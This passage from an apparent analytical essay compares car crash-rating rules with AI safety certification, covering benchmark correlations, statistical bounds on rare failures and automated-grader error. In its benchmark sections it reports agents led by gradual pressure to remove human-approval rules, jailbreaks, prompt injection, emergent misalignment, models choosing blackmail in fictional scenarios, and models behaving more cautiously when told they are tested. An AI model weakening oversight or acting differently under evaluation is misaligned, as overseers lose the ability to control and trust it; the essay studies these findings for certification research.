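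Van Ratingen estimated that of 60 existing cars with five stars for adult protection, 18 would have had five stars overall under the 2009 rules and none under the 2012 rules. Some of the drop came from new tests and higher required averages, and Euro NCAP had to estimate some of the data. Still, a car could no longer get a top rating just by protecting adults well.

In 2026, Euro NCAP stopped using a weighted average to determine stars. The *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the tests into four stages, each worth 100 points: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. For five stars, a car will eventually need at least 80 points in every stage. To give manufacturers time, the minimum for safe driving is 60 in 2026 and 70 in 2027, and the minimum for crash avoidance is 70 in 2026 only. Euro NCAP now uses the weighted average only to choose the best cars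 in each class at the end of the year. This matches Lonkar's recommendation to set the standard with minimums and rank with an average.

The protocol still allows a little offsetting. A car can transfer up to five surplus points between safe driving and crash avoidance, or between crash avoidance and crash protection, but not between safe driving and crash protection. For example, a car with 76 points for safe driving and 86 for crash avoidance can use its surplus in crash avoidance to cover its four-point shortfall in safe driving. Euro NCAP introduced this rule mainly to make ratings less sensitive to small changes in scores. It also reasons that neighbouring stages partly address the same crashes, so good brakes can make up for a slightly worse warning system.

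An AI certifier could adopt the same principle. If a model's refusals and its developer's monitoring both prevent cyber attacks, better monitoring can reasonably make up for slightly weaker refusals. Better monitoring for cyber attacks is not a comparable reason to accept a model that gives users more help with self-harm.

Euro NCAP limits this kind of substitution even when two measures prevent the same harm. A car gets no points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, such as by automatic braking, unless it also has at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting them when it hits them, such as with a softer bonnet.

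Within a stage, points add up, so good results can still offset a bad one. Suppose the invented car gets 37 of 40 points for frontal impacts, 14 of 15 for the side barrier, 2 of 10 for the pole, 8 of 10 for protection on the far side from an impact, 5 of 5 for rear impacts and 16 of 20 for pedestrians and cyclists. That makes 82 points for crash protection. If it also has more than 80 in each of the other three stages, it meets every minimum for five stars.

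Under a further rule, a car can get at most four stars if any critical body region is rated red, as happens when the pole crushes the driver dummy's chest badly enough. Four stars is still a good rating for a car with such a serious weakness.

### The IIHS award and the law

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, comes closest to an all-must-pass rule. It gives its Top Safety Pick award only to cars that reach a required rating in every test on a list, which it revises regularly. Its individual ratings also limit offsetting. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation* (2006) describes how every car starts with a rating of Good and loses it through demerits, such as those for injuries to the dummy or damage to the passenger compartment.

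If the IIHS applied its award rule to the six US results, the invented car would lose the award because of the pole test. In practice, the car might well qualify, because the institute's own side test uses a moving barrier instead of a pole. The strictness of a rule that requires a good result in every test depends on which tests it includes.

All three programmes add to legal standards that every car must already meet. NHTSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stars as information about protection beyond what the law requires. For example, NHTSA based its barrier test on the federal side-impact standard but ran it five miles per hour faster. A manufacturer must recall and repair any car that fails a legal standard, but a bad star rating does not require it to do either.

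Since 2022, new types of car in Europe have had to include a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit. Euro NCAP now also checks on real roads whether these systems recognise the limit correctly, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

The legal standards make a weighted average much less risky. Under the US formula alone, the invented car would keep five stars even if its injury risk in the pole test were 65%. But the federal standard includes a pole test with its own injury limits, so such a car would probably be illegal to sell. AI systems given a pooled score such as AILuminate's don't have to meet comparable legal minimums for each hazard. The US example therefore supports using an average alongside separate limits, but gives little support for replacing those limits with an average.

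### Ratings and real injuries

Car crash ratings, unlike AI benchmarks, are also backed by evidence that better test results go with fewer deaths. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, studied US crashes from 2000 to 2009 in which another vehicle or object struck the driver's side. They calculated the share of drivers who died, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Compared with drivers of cars rated Poor, drivers of cars rated Good were 70% less likely to die, those in cars rated Acceptable 64% and those in cars rated Marginal 49%.

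Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports of collisions between two cars. Because both cars were in the same crash, comparing the injuries in each helps to control for crash severity. Cars with three or four stars had about 30% less risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating. The risk of minor injury did not differ significantly.

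Both studies are observational, so differences in how people drive could explain part of the results, although the adjustments and paired comparisons make a purely accidental link unlikely. The studies support the individual tests but don't show how to combine their results. Teoh and Lund examined one type of crash, and Lie and Tingvall used ratings from before Euro NCAP combined its separate areas. To compare the rules, researchers would need to find cars that an average and a set of minimums rate differently, then check which rule better predicts injuries.

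### Designing to the test

Manufacturers respond to what the programmes measure. In 2012, the IIHS introduced a small-overlap test, in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier. This kind of crash is dangerous because the impact misses the main energy-absorbing structures. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and many were soon rated Good.

In 2016, the IIHS reported passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that were all rated Good for driver protection. Only one protected the passenger well enough for the same rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened the driver's side, which the IIHS already tested, and done less for the passenger's side. The IIHS then began to rate passenger protection, and made it a condition of its higher award, Top Safety Pick+, from 2018.

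Neither an average nor an all-must-pass rule would have revealed the problem earlier, because there was no passenger-side result. The award may even have encouraged the problem, since a manufacturer could lose it over the driver's side but not the passenger's. Requiring a good result in every test gives a strong incentive to fix tested weaknesses but none to look for others.

Legal minimums can have the same effect. In *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, Ellway, Sandner and colleagues write that manufacturers design seat belts and airbags mainly for a mid-sized man because the law requires nothing more. Small women have a higher risk of leg injuries, and older people are about twice as likely to be injured as younger ones.

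Euro NCAP has responded by varying the tests. Since 2026, its frontal assessment has covered small women, mid-sized men and large men at impact speeds of 35, 50 and 56 km/h, though not every combination. Crashing a car for each case would cost too much, so Euro NCAP uses full crashes for some, sled tests for others and computer simulations for the rest. Manufacturers run the simulations, and Euro NCAP accepts them only if they match the sled tests closely enough.

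AI developers can also improve a model only where it is tested. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests in English may comply with the same requests in another language, and its English violation rate would not reveal this. Separate limits for each hazard would prevent a good fraud result from hiding a bad weapons result, but good results on weapons in English could still hide bad ones in French.

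## Whether failures in different hazard categories occur together

A single safety score keeps most of the information in the separate hazard results if the systems that do best on fraud also do best on weapons and privacy. But if a system can be among the best on fraud and among the worst on weapons, a certifier who sees only the single score will miss a difference they need to know about. Similarly, good results in English are evidence about French only if systems that refuse dangerous requests in one language usually refuse them in the other.

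Failures in different hazard categories can occur together in two senses. Results are correlated across models when the models that do better in one category tend to do better in another. Failures are joint when one cause, such as a jailbreak, makes a single model fail in several categories at once. Correlation across models favours a summary score, while joint failures undermine any claim that a system's separate certificates are independent. Either can exist without the other. A developer that spends heavily on safety may improve every category through separate work, which produces a correlation without any shared weakness. A new jailbreak may defeat every model's refusals equally, which causes joint failures without changing how the models rank.

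Certifying on an average can be unsafe even when violation rates in different hazard categories are perfectly correlated. Suppose three systems have violation rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% on fraud, and 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.3% on weapons. Their averages of 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% rank them correctly for both hazards, but all three would pass a 1% limit on the average while exceeding 1% on weapons. A certifier who knew the pattern could lower the limit on the average to 0.5%. But learning the pattern requires measuring the categories separately, and the next system may not follow it.

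### Uneven results

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports tests of 20 commercial models, run in May and June 2025 with a tool made by Contreras's employer, Aymara. Each model received about 23 prompts in each of ten domains. The mean safety score (the share of responses the tool judged safe) was 73.2%. Twelve models had a perfect score in at least one domain. Yet none of the six best models, all with averages above 83%, gave safe answers to even half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall score, 86.2%, and the highest in that domain, 45.5%.

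| Domain | Mean safety score | Range across the 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3–100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0–100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0–100% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7–100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0–90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1–45.5% |

Part of the weakness on privacy comes from how Contreras defined a violation. One prompt asked for song lyrics presented as part of Adele's next album. The policy forbids content falsely attributed to real people, but Contreras acknowledges that developers may see such a request as creative or satirical.

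Most models did poorly in the same domains, so their profiles are uneven in similar ways. The published statistics imply that differences between domains account for about 64% of the variation in the 200 scores, and differences between models for about 15%. The remaining 21% comes from chance and from the strengths and weaknesses of particular models in particular domains. These figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.35 between two domains, though chance probably lowered it because there were so few prompts. Contreras found no significant difference between any two models, but that analysis treated the large differences between domains as noise, so it probably understated how consistently some models did better than others.

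With a correlation of 0.35, a model with a lower overall score can easily have a higher score in its worst domain. Grok 3 came 13th overall with 68.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 86.0%, but Grok's lowest domain score was 40.9% and Claude's was 31.8%. That gap is only two answers out of 22, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme weak spot, found by testing nine models as agents that work with files in a simulated office. The user usually starts with harmless requests and later asks for a dangerous change. In one scenario, the agent reads a company's policy for releasing AI models, corrects a figure in it and looks for whatever is delaying the next release. The user then asks it to remove the requirement for human approval. The attack counts as successful only if the file ends up in the unsafe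 state, regardless of what the agent writes to the user.

Across all scenarios, 44.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 93.3% in the "loss of control" category, where the agent weakens people's ability to supervise AI systems.

An agent that never edited anything would resist every attack, so Bisconti and colleagues also calculate a Safe Agency Score, which rewards usefulness as well as resistance:

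SAS = b × max(e − u, 0)

Here b is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes correctly, e is the share of harmless tasks in which it changes a file, and u is the share of attacks in which it makes the unsafe change. For GPT-5.3 Codex, e was 91.9% and u was 23.1%, a gap of 68.8 points. It completed nearly all the harmless tasks correctly, so its score of 68.5%, the best of the nine, was close to that gap.

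| Model | Harmless tasks with a file change | Successful attacks, all categories | Successful attacks, loss of control | SAS, all categories | SAS, loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91.9% | 23.1% | 100% | 68.5% | 0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 83.6% | 20.6% | 100% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 20.5% | 80% | 45.2% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.1% | 25.0% | 70% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

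All nine models, including the four not in the table, scored zero on loss of control. The formula gives zero whenever an agent makes unsafe changes at least as often as harmless ones, so Kimi, which resisted 30% of these attacks, got the same score as models that resisted none. The attack success rates are more informative here. A buyer who saw only the overall figures for GPT-5.3 Codex would not know that every loss-of-control attack on it had worked.

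Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models more to refuse help with weapons and cyber attacks, and that requests to loosen an approval rule look like ordinary office work. The evidence about any one model is weak because the researchers ran each scenario only once per model. There were also probably only ten loss-of-control scenarios, since the success rates in that category are all multiples of 10%. But nine models from different developers did badly in that category, which is hard to attribute to chance.

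### Correlations across models

Models that do well on one test often do well on another because they are more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far this explains scores on safety benchmarks. They took 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then compared it with each safety benchmark by rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

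People had used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences, to measure alignment, but their scores correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. Capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so these two benchmarks worked much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present general progress as progress on safety. If a composite score includes such tests, a developer can raise it by training a larger model, even if that model is just as likely to help with an attack.

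The models in this comparison ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. Such a wide range makes correlations look stronger than they would among the similar models a buyer usually chooses between.

Later research has found that safety tests agree with one another less than capability tests do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that gave unreliable results or barely separated the models. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models so similarly that the researchers could not distinguish the two abilities. Safety tests often disagreed even when meant to measure the same thing. Many correlations between two tests of bias, or between two tests of refusal, were close to zero or negative. Tests of ethics, bias and privacy were more closely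 related to capability than to other tests of the same concept.

BBQ, a widely reported bias test, asks questions such as whether the man or the woman in a passage is strong when the passage doesn't say. A biased model may guess the man, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if they shared a format, such as free answers marked by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. A benchmark like AILuminate uses the same format for every category and the same panel of models to mark the answers, so its category results may look more closely related than the underlying behaviour is.

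Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated how many separate traits underlie models' scores on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated the ability of 134 models on each benchmark, adjusting for question difficulty, then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden traits that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single factor fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical criteria.

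The researchers chose three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so a plain average of the eight benchmarks counts much the same behaviour twice. Both correlated negatively with a test that penalises models for refusing harmless requests. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal scores by making it refuse more of everything.

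Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names only summarise patterns in the data, and that they cannot clearly tell whether there are two factors or three. Given the effect of format that Desai and colleagues found, the factors may also partly reflect how each benchmark's answers were marked. Language models marked all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, while both benchmarks in the contextual-harm factor relied on matching set phrases.

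The best evidence for a single trait comes from a narrower study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which applies factor analysis to models' responses on MultiJail, a multilingual set of jailbreak prompts. The largest factor was more than seven times the size of the next, and results for different kinds of harm were highly correlated. This study matches the hazard categories of a chatbot certificate more closely than the other factor study does, because its prompts all ask for something harmful and differ mainly in subject.

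Contreras's ten domains also shared a format, yet scores on them were only moderately correlated. One explanation is that several domains tested more than refusal. A model could violate the policy on professional advice by leaving out a disclaimer, and a developer who trains a model to refuse bomb recipes has no reason to expect it to add disclaimers. A pooled score probably loses little information when every category measures refusal of plainly harmful requests, but it loses much more when it combines refusal with truthfulness, privacy or the behaviour of agents.

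The clearest example of disagreement between safety benchmarks comes from tests of agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, InjecAgent tests whether hidden instructions in the data can hijack an agent, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model on AgentHarm but the second easiest to hijack. It also had one of the lowest scores on a test of scientific knowledge, so it may have done little harm because it could not finish the tasks. GPT-4.1 nano was the hardest to hijack but ranked 13th for safety on AgentHarm.

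Test results agreed more closely when two tests measured the same behaviour. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, both of which score compliance with harmful requests. Models with more general knowledge completed more of the ordinary customer-service tasks but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios.

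Showing that two hazards occur together, or trade off against each other, requires far more than seven models. In the same study, R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict when seven models were tested, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

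### Failures with a common cause

A certifier also has to consider whether a single cause could make a model fail in many categories at once. Suppose a system has 12 certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 54% chance that all 12 certificates are right and almost no chance that all 12 are wrong. If the only possible cause of error is an undiscovered jailbreak that works in all 12 categories, there is a 95% chance that all are right and a 5% chance that all are wrong. The expected number of wrong certificates is 0.6 in both cases, but the shared cause makes failure in every category a realistic possibility.

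Refusals are a likely source of such failures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* interprets its single factor as evidence that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. Correlations across models cannot establish this, because a developer could produce the same correlations by training refusals for each harm separately and with equal care. But the paper also cites research which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. If so, someone who can modify the model may be able to suppress its refusals for every hazard at once. According to the paper, some gaps will probably remain in particular kinds of harm, since other studies have found weaker secondary directions.

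A common cause can affect some hazard categories more than others. Bisconti and colleagues used similar gradual pressure throughout their benchmark. With GLM 5.1, it succeeded in 100% of loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of cyber attack scenarios, 50% of scenarios on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 10% of scenarios based on high-risk uses under the EU AI Act. The same weakness could therefore invalidate several hazard-specific certificates while the pooled failure rate still looked moderate.

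Training can also damage behaviour unrelated to its subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models (trained them further) to write insecure code. The models began to behave badly in ways unrelated to coding. Some claimed, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in 2025.

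*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, summarises the original comparisons. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws, so an inspector who checked only the code in a training set could miss the danger.

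These experiments used training data chosen for its flaws, so they show that a narrow change can cause failures in other hazard categories, but not how often ordinary updates do this. They are still a good reason not to let a developer retest only the category that an update seems to concern. If a developer fine-tunes a model on code and retests it only for cyber attacks, its old certificates for self-harm and weapons may no longer be valid because of emergent misalignment. MLCommons' rule that a changed system counts as untested is safer, though it costs more.

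A system that recognises when it is being tested could make the certificates for every hazard wrong at once, without any change in training. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then looked for unusual patterns in the answers, such as a model handling difficult questions safely but failing easy ones. They set the method to raise a false alarm for 10% of genuine models. It detected about 90% of runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category, but 35% of runs in which it was cautious in every category, because a model that improves everywhere looks like an ordinary, safer model.

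Comparing the results with the same model's earlier ones worked much better, detecting 84% of the runs with caution in every category. Using both methods raised detection to at least 94%. A certifier would need an honest earlier result, which may not exist for a new model. The researchers produced the behaviour with explicit instructions, and a model that had learned to deceive its testers might be harder to catch.

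Some weaknesses shared across hazard categories are easier to find than others. When testers discover a jailbreak that works on weapons requests, they can try it on fraud, self-harm and every other category before deciding which certificates to withdraw. If it works in all of them, withdrawing only the weapons certificate would leave the other certificates in force even though they rely on the same broken safeguard.

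## What testing can show about rare and worst-case failures

Until someone finds a jailbreak like that, a system's test record may contain no violations. Its true violation rate could still be above zero, but a long clean record makes a high rate implausible. A certifier can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be, given the record.

### No violations in n tests

Suppose testers draw n prompts independently and at random, and the system's true violation rate is p. Each prompt gets a safe answer with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A certifier who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left, U, satisfies

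(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. In medicine, this approximation is called the "rule of three". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in emergency medicine and the similar bounds that reliability engineers need for parts that have never failed.

If a system answered all 12,000 AILuminate prompts safely, the upper bound on its pooled violation rate would be 0.025%. The bound for each category would be 0.3%, because each has only 1,000 prompts. The pooled bound doesn't lower the bound for weapons, because a weapons violation rate of 0.3% would still give a pooled rate of 0.025% if the rate in every other category were zero.

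Lonkar calculates that bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 2,995 tests without a failure. A certifier who wanted this bound in each of the 12 categories would need nearly 36,000 prompts, three times as many as the official set contains.

Any violations raise the number of prompts required. The following figures are for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence.

| Violations found | Prompts needed | Measured rate |
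|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 4 | 913 | 0.44% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

A system with a measured rate of 0.8% would need roughly 7,000 prompts. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns control software that learns by trial and error, describes the same pattern. About 45 runs of a simulated robot without a failure can certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. The paper suggests testing in stages and continuing only while certification looks feasible. The certifier has to plan these stages in advance, because a tester who keeps adding prompts until the bound happens to fall below the limit will certify too many bad systems.

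In the worked example of systems A and B, system B passed a 1% limit with 16 violations in 2,000 prompts per category. The 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1.2%, so the test did not establish that the true rate was within the limit. That would have required at most 12 violations per category. The margin factor of 2 allowed 10, which is only slightly stricter than sampling error requires and leaves little room for other errors.

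### Wrongful acceptance and rejection

A test with few prompts can protect the public only by rejecting many systems that meet the limit. If the limit is a 1% violation rate and the test uses 299 prompts with no violations allowed, a system with a true violation rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same figure. Larger tests can allow some violations and still keep the chance of wrongly accepting a system at 5% or less.

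| Prompts | Violations allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% | 9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 95% | 44% | 10% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 12 | Over 99% | 79% | 19% | 4% |

A developer who wants to pass reliably therefore has to build a system with a failure rate well below the limit or pay for a larger test. Even with 2,000 prompts, a system with a failure rate of 0.8% fails the test four times out of five, although it meets the limit.

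### Requiring a pass in every category

If a system must pass every test to be certified, running many tests requires no statistical correction to limit the chance of wrongful certification. Such a correction is usually needed because each test is another chance of a false result. Suppose a system exceeds its limit for weapons and nowhere else. To be certified, it must pass all 12 tests, including the weapons test, which it passes at most 5% of the time. The other 11 tests can only lower its chance of certification, so that chance is at most 5% however many categories there are and whether or not their results are related. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

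If the certifier also publishes the 12 upper bounds and claims 95% confidence that all of them are right, the bounds need a correction. As Lonkar points out, 95% confidence in each bound does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the categories. After 1,000 clean prompts, the bound for each category then rises from 0.3% to 0.55%, and reaching a bound of 0.1% takes about 5,500 clean prompts instead of 3,000.

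A good system is much more likely to fail under the all-must-pass rule. If it passes each of 12 independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all of them only 54% of the time. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2% in every category has about these pass rates when each test uses 1,000 prompts and the limit is 1%. With 2,000 prompts per category, the same system passes all 12 tests more than 99% of the time. The problem therefore comes mainly from small tests, and a certifier can fix it by using more prompts instead of letting good results in one category offset bad results in another. The problem is also less severe if results in different categories tend to rise and fall together.

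Rejecting good systems also makes the certificates less trustworthy. Suppose 50 sound systems apply, along with 50 that are just over the limit on one hazard. If the sound systems pass 54% of the time and the others 5%, the certifier issues about 27 deserved certificates and two or three undeserved ones. More than 8% of the certificates are wrong, even though each unsafe system had only a 5% chance of getting one.

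### Licensing exams

Professional licensing bodies face the same choice. In the United States, candidates for certified public accountant must pass each of four exam sections, and a high mark in one cannot make up for a low mark in another. Specialists in educational testing call this a conjunctive rule. The usual statistical objection is that a section has fewer questions than the whole exam, so its mark is less reliable and more of the competent candidates fail by bad luck.

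Retakes make competent candidates less likely to fail. A candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of four sections has an 81% chance of passing them all at the first attempt. If the candidate may retake each failed section once, this rises to 99%. But retakes also help incompetent candidates. Someone with a 5% chance of passing a section has a 19% chance of passing it at least once in four attempts.

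AI developers would presumably also ask for retests. A certifier that allowed up to four attempts could keep the total chance of wrongful acceptance at 5% by allowing 1.25% on each attempt. For a 1% limit on the failure rate, the number of prompts a system must pass without a failure would rise from 299 to 436 per attempt. Each attempt would need new prompts, since a developer could otherwise train the system on the ones it had failed. The comparison with an accounting exam has limits, because a candidate's knowledge changes slowly, while a developer can change a system's behaviour overnight and break something else in the process.

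### Errors by automated graders

All these calculations assume that the testers know which answers are unsafe. In practice, language models usually decide, and they make two kinds of error. The false-safe rate, a, is the share of unsafe answers that the grader passes, and the false-unsafe rate, b, is the share of safe answers that it flags. If the true violation rate is r, the measured rate is on average

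m = (1 − a)r + b(1 − r)

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested eight open models under attack. Its grader marked 16.4% of violating responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as violating. If those error rates applied to every response, a system that never gave an unsafe answer would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, and a system with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 40.2%. With 1,000 prompts per system, chance could easily hide that difference.

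FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, reports a very different balance of errors in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It compared the combined verdicts of three automated graders with human labels on 600 responses. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of safe responses but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. They missed 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity.

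A certifier who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

r = (m − b) / (1 − a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from research on imperfect diagnostic tests. The paper estimates the error rates from human-labelled answers and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one example, about 200 labelled answers narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. An interval that wide can be good enough for comparing the accuracy of two chatbots, but it is far too wide for checking a 1% limit.

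The correction works poorly when the violation rate is near zero, because almost everything the grader flags is then a false alarm. Suppose the grader has the same error rates as the FAR.AI graders, and the certifier has estimated the false-unsafe rate from 400 safe answers. Even with unlimited test prompts, the standard error of the corrected violation rate would be about one percentage point, as large as the limit. To reduce it to a tenth of a point, people would have to label about 41,000 safe answers.

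It would be cheaper to have people check every answer the grader flags. This would remove false alarms but not misses, so a test with no recorded failures would support a weaker bound on the failure rate than it would with a perfect grader. At the FAR.AI miss rates, bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 4,500 prompts with no recorded failures in biology and 3,400 in cybersecurity, compared with 3,000 for a perfect grader. The same grader can therefore require a different sample size for each hazard, which a pooled error rate would hide.

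Graders' errors also depend on the subject and the test conditions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares graders' verdicts with human checks of 6,442 answers that models gave under attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance, partly because attacks produce answers unlike those used to validate the graders.

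This undermines the correction, which assumes that the grader makes errors as often on the new system's answers as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch can seriously distort the corrected rate when the grader is weak, because the formula divides the mismatch by 1 − a − b, which is 0.457 with the MLCommons error rates. If the grader flags one percentage point fewer of a system's safe answers than expected, the corrected violation rate will be about two points too low. A certifier should therefore label some answers from each system it tests, and from each hazard category.

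### Dependence between prompts

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are independent, but testers often make many prompts from one template. If a system handles one version safely, it will probably handle similar versions safely too, so the extra prompts provide less evidence than independent tests would. Lonkar also warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent tests of a document reader.

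Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose a category has 1,000 prompts, 10 from each of 100 templates, and ρ = 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 182, so a test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1.6%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent prompts would support.

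The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses different attacks to create multiple versions of only 24 original prompts per hazard category. If all versions of a prompt succeeded or failed together, even a clean record on every version would support an upper bound of only about 12% on the failure rate. The attacks differ, so the true bound is presumably lower, but it cannot be calculated from the number of prompts alone. MLCommons decided not to publish each system's results by hazard, saying that the small number of original prompts and the grader's error rate kept it from giving adequate margins of error. For the same reasons, the benchmark cannot yet support a separate certificate for each hazard.

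A related problem arises when several components of a composite score are measured on the same test sample, because their errors may be related. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies a score that combines a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals that treated the errors in the three measures as independent contained the true score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, depending on how the errors were related. Intervals based on recalculating all three measures on the same resampled data contained it between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time.

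Sokolov and colleagues also show that these correlations barely affect the uncertainty of a score based on the lowest result, because one component determines the score. The exception is when two results nearly tie. This makes the score's margin of error easier to calculate, though the score still doesn't reflect the other components' results.

### Averages within a category

The violation rate for a single hazard is also an average over many topics and wordings. Suppose 4 of 1,000 weapons prompts concern the same danger, and the system answers those four unsafely and all the others safely. Its violation rate is 0.4%, so it passes a 1% limit even under the strict test that allows four violations.

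The certifier could make that danger its own category, but supporting a bound of 0.1% on its violation rate would take another 3,000 prompts with no violations. The new category would still mix different topics and wordings, so critics of pooling could repeat their objection at every level, and at some point the certifier has to accept an average. The certifier can reasonably stop dividing categories once the violations within each one are about equally severe.

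Rewording a query can greatly change how often models answer unsafely, even when the subject stays the same. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested four Chinese models with 538 plain queries and 8,877 versions they had altered to disguise the risk. The models gave unsafe answers to 0.93% to 3.35% of the plain queries and 11.68% to 30.05% of the altered ones. A category's violation rate therefore depends heavily on how many disguised prompts the testers include. The researchers also compared seven automated graders on the altered queries, and none was best both at catching unsafe answers and at avoiding false alarms.

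*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) shows how much an average over wordings can hide. Its Systemic Risk Index, released in September 2026, covers 18 models and uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The index's four categories come from the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

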